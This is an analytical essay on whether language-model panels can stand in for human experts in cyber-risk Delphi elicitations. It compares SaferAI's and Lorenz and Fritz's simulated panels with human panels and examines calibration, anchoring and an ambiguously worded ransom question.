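SaferAI's nine human experts needed weeks for one risk model, so SaferAI used a language model to simulate the experts for the other eight. A simulated panel takes minutes, can answer 50 questions without fatigue, and can start again with no memory of its earlier answers. Its answers are hard to check, however, because they concern the same unmeasurable quantities as the human experts' answers.

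### How a language model plays a panel

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, automate the whole Delphi procedure. They write five expert personas, such as a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory and a former intelligence officer who studies how attackers behave, and give each to a separate copy of the same model. Each copy receives the evidence a human panellist would get, including the attack scenario, the baseline and the test task, and returns an estimate with a written reason. Another copy, acting as facilitator, summarises the spread of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without recommending a figure. The five copies then revise or confirm their answers, and the panel's estimate is the mean.

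The organisers can also choose whether to ask each simulated expert every question in a new conversation or all of them in one. Separate conversations prevent one answer from anchoring the next, while a single conversation makes the answers more consistent but lets an early mistake affect later ones.

The personas are meant to create disagreement, because a model asked the same question five times tends to give much the same answer. They seem to make little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five with identical superforecasters, the panel's estimates moved by an average of 3.0 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the personas' expertise. But a simpler explanation fits the result at least as well: the underlying model determines the answer, whichever persona it is given. SaferAI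 also found that a second round of simulated estimates did little to improve their quality, and used only one.

### The simulated ransomware panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues created SaferAI's panel by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas. They instructed each simulated expert to break the test task into steps, judge how hard the steps were, make a first estimate and consider what its range implied before giving a final answer. They then compared the results with those of the nine human experts on the ransomware model.

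The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. If the number of groups and the number of attempts were both 70% too low, the estimated total damage would be too low by a factor of 11. The human panel's estimate of total risk was indeed much higher than the simulated one, in places by more than a factor of ten.

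The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds because both panels saw the baselines. If a stage has a baseline of 80% and the humans raise it to 88%, an expert who just repeats the baseline is within 10% of their answer. It would be useful to compare how much closer the simulated experts came to the human answers than the baselines did.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. Murray, Quarks and colleagues say this could reflect real agreement or personas that are too similar. Other researchers have found the same loss of variety when using personas to simulate survey respondents. The human experts' estimates of total risk developed longer tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen. The simulated estimates showed no such pattern.

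In two of the other risk models, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage was lower with current AI than with no AI at all. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that current tools would mislead attackers or slow them down, and partly because they gave narrow ranges. For example, if the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anything from 0 to 100, its mean under the modellers' PERT formula is (0 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6, or about 23. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 12 but gives limits of 6 and 18, the mean falls by almost half, to 12, even though the estimate was meant to show that AI helps.

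The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for harder test tasks. The instructions ruled this out, because the hypothetical model could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray, Quarks and colleagues offer three explanations. The simulated experts may have been judging how relevant each task was to the crime. Their sense of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking. Or the difference may come from the human experts, who saw all the tasks at once and may have felt obliged to give steadily rising estimates.

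Some evidence from human experts supports the first explanation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, Krys says that human experts have also objected that a task wasn't really relevant to the step they had to estimate. Two of the pilot's experts lowered an estimate for this reason. If the simulated experts were doing the same, their jagged answers may reflect more thought than the humans' smooth ones.

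### Tests for estimates that nobody can check

Lorenz and Fritz can't check estimates of how much AI helps criminals against the truth, so they set two conditions that any reliable estimator should meet. First, on similar questions with known answers, the estimates should follow the true values, and the ranges should contain those values about as often as the experts claim. Second, the estimates should improve when the organisers add relevant evidence and fall back towards guesswork when they remove it. These conditions can rule out a panel, but meeting them doesn't show that its estimates are right. They treat agreement with human panels and sensible written reasons as supporting evidence.

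The questions with known answers came from the hacking benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which covers 1,507 software flaws. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked for the missing one. For panels built on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error on Cybench was under five percentage points. When the models had to recall the Cybench scores without seeing any others, their average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, so they weren't simply reciting published results.

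Hiding the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark reduced the Cybench correlation to around zero or below. On BountyBench it stayed at about 0.82, because each agent has three scores there and the numbers alone reveal a lot. Every agent was bad at finding flaws, and most were much better at fixing them.

Both conditions look well met, but the task was fairly easy. OpenAI's Codex coding tool fixed 90% of BountyBench's flaws with either the o3 or the o4-mini model, and Anthropic's similar tool fixed 87.5%, so anyone who sees two of these scores can guess the third. The rule that Lorenz and Fritz used for comparison on Cybench and CyberGym was also a weak baseline. It predicts that the hidden agent will score the average of the others. Removing a high score lowers that average, so the rule's predictions always have a correlation of exactly −1 with the actual scores. A rule that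 predicts a slightly better score than that of the same company's last model would have been harder to beat.

The simulated experts' written reasons can also sound expert but be wrong. To show how evidence improves reasoning, Lorenz and Fritz quote a simulated expert who placed GPT-4o at about 30% on Cybench because it was "clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%)". They call the estimate reasonable, but GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of the tasks, fewer than o3-mini. The panel's average errors were much smaller than this one.

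The simulated experts were overconfident too. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, and a range called plausible should be more likely than not to contain the truth. The laboratory experiments showed the same problem in people, so a risk modeller who switches from human to simulated experts should not expect better ranges.

The bigger difficulty is that these tests don't cover criminals. Someone who studies AI leaderboards every day but has never heard of a ransomware affiliate could pass all of them. Language models' record on ordinary forecasting questions is slightly more relevant. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from 2024. In one, a system that looked up information came close to the accuracy of human crowds. In the other, the combined forecasts of several models were statistically indistinguishable from a crowd's. Today's models are far stronger and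 may well do better. But unlike the question of how likely a gang is to get past a company's defences, the questions in those studies had answers within a reasonable time.

### Comparisons with three human panels

The first human study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated was SaferAI's malware pilot, which had two groups of experts. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise that the simulated panel was closer to a human group than the human groups were to each other. This is a weak test, because a panel exactly halfway between the groups would be 8.3 points from each and would pass without matching either. The Opus panel gave higher estimates than even group A, by an average of 12.8 points.

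The simulated panels' agreement with group A would be reassuring only if group A was right, which nobody knows. If its members were anchoring on difficulty, the simulated experts may have done the same, since Lorenz and Fritz showed them the tasks in the same ascending order and let them remember their earlier answers. The third task gives some reason to suspect this. Human experts had doubted that its long solving time reflected real difficulty, and the two groups' estimates averaged 30% and 39%, while the simulated panels' estimates were 51–61%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the inflated time may have raised the models' estimates, which would mean that the models followed the difficulty ranking on a task where the human experts doubted it.

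The second comparison used SaferAI's ransomware panel. (Fritz is also one of the authors of SaferAI's report on that panel, so the two teams aren't fully independent.) For a model able to solve the hardest test task, the final medians were:

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

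Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year from the humans' medians, 8,400 from GPT-5.1's and 157,500 from Opus's. The two simulated panels used similar personas and evidence, yet their totals differ by a factor of about 19. Changing the personas in the earlier test moved the estimates by a few points. Five personas played by one model share that model's errors, so the spread of estimates within a panel badly understates the uncertainty.

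The stated reasons didn't explain this gap. Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as the police and the limited number of victims, equally often, but attached very different numbers to them. Sonnet 4.5, the Claude model in SaferAI's own simulated panel, had erred in the opposite direction from Opus, with quantities well below the humans'. The prompts and procedure differed, so the model may not be the only reason, but an assessor who had run either panel alone would have had no warning of the error.

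For their third comparison, Lorenz and Fritz used a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Earlier attempts by others to imitate human panels with AI had mixed results. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues in which AI and human ratings of future scenarios had a correlation of 0.64, but the AI ratings tended to be more extreme, and attempts to create digital twins of particular experts failed.

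### How the written reasons exposed an ambiguous question

The simulated panels' estimates of ransom size started at about a third of the human ones because of how the question was worded. SaferAI's sheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000, then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The risk model has a separate factor for whether the victim pays, so the estimate should have covered only victims who pay, which is how the human experts answered. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel instead multiplied 30% by $550,000 and started from $165,000.

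Their reading of the words was fair, but a modeller who used it would double-count the victims who refuse to pay. This would reduce the baseline ransom per successful attack to 30% of $165,000, or about $50,000.

Lorenz and Fritz then made the condition explicit and asked again. The table gives the median first-round estimates in thousands of dollars. The human panel answered only the original version.

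| | Original: easiest task | Original: hardest task | Reworded: easiest task | Reworded: hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 panel | 180 | 220 | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 575 | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human panel | 550 | 750 | – | – |

For GPT-5.1, the rewording removed nearly all of the gap. On the hardest task, its estimate went from 71% below the humans' to 7% below, while Opus's went from 23% below to 33% above. Opus's original estimate had looked fairly close to the humans' because its starting figure was too low, but this was partly offset by a much steeper estimated rise in ransoms from AI than the humans gave.

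The misreading might also explain the largest gap that Murray, Quarks and colleagues report between SaferAI's simulated and human panels, which is 70%. A simulated expert who starts from $165,000 is exactly 70% below one who starts from $550,000, though this may be a coincidence. They attribute the low estimates to a general caution in simulated experts, but it would be worth checking how Sonnet 4.5 read this question.

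The GPT-5.1 experts' published reasons included the multiplication, so anyone who read them could find the problem. The Opus experts' published reasons included only things like modest improvements in finding valuable data, and the $165,000 appeared only in the private reasoning that the model produces before its answer.

Discussion made the problem worse. One Opus expert had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. The facilitator then reported in a summary that a single expert was much higher than the rest, and this expert cut its estimate to $275,000, writing in its working that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Across the exercise, about half of the simulated experts' reasons referred to the panel's average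 or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts'. The first round has no feedback to cite, so nearly every reason in the second round must have done so.

### Do language models anchor?

Language models are also prone to anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how a number in the question changes the probabilities that six open-source models assign to possible answers. Most of the shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely between models. The study included new questions and anchors as well as the famous ones, which models may have memorised from psychology textbooks along with the results.

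*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) traced anchoring in language models to the early layers of the network. None of the remedies it tested eliminated anchoring, but letting the model reason before answering helped most. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that collecting several estimates from a model isn't a reliable remedy either.

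*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises Owusu and Feldman as finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when their answer is accurate. A model should be very unsure how many criminal groups will exist once AI can solve a particular puzzle, so an assessor who gives it a baseline of ten is supplying an anchor in the conditions where anchors seem to have the most effect.

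Reasoning may also have drawbacks as a remedy. The simulated experts worked out the $165,000 figure, which wasn't printed on SaferAI's sheet, and then based their estimates on it, adding a percentage for each harder task.

Lorenz and Fritz's two conditions would not detect anchoring, because they require estimates to move when relevant evidence arrives but not to stay put when an irrelevant number does. In the ice sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel measurements made after the original elicitation. These showed that ice loss had stayed close to its earlier trend, with differences of 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres of sea level that were smaller than their margins of error. The panel's median for the year 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. That fall is sensible if the panel had expected the melting to speed up by now, but anchoring on a few very small numbers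 could also produce it. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a fall of 20% is the right size. Repeating the run with equally small numbers about an unrelated subject would show how much of the fall was anchoring.

### Experiments that only a simulated panel allows

Organisers can rerun a simulated panel without the baseline, or with the same 50 questions in a hundred different orders, whereas human experts can't forget a baseline they have seen and won't answer the questions that many times. Lorenz and Fritz present this as one of the method's main attractions, since organisers could change one assumption or remove one piece of evidence at a time and see how the estimate changes. They did this with the wording of the ransom question, the personas and the ice measurements. They don't report shuffling the order of the tasks or removing the baseline, the two changes that would bear most directly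 on the suspicions about SaferAI's panels.

Testing the effect of task order would be inexpensive. Repeating the pilot with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and $1.69, so running all 120 possible orders of its five tasks would cost about $200 and take ten hours, or less if several ran at once. If the hardest task averaged 55% when it came last and 40% when it came first, the order would account for 15 percentage points. Further runs in which the simulated experts saw each task with no memory of the others would show which figure was closer to an unprompted answer.

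The baseline needs a slightly different test, because a good estimator should use it. Organisers could give some panels a baseline of 10%, others 25% and others 40%, and see whether the proportional uplift stayed the same. They could also leave out the baseline and ask for the chance of success with and without AI. If the panel then put the unaided figure at 10%, the organisers would know that supplying a baseline of 25% had replaced part of the experts' own judgement.

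The results would describe the language model, and people might behave differently. For example, the ransom question confused eight of ten simulated experts and apparently none of the nine humans. But the results would show an organiser which features of a questionnaire are worth testing with human experts, who may have time for only one such comparison. Using a simulated panel to find confusing questions and reword them before the humans see them takes even less effort, and doesn't depend on the simulated estimates being right.
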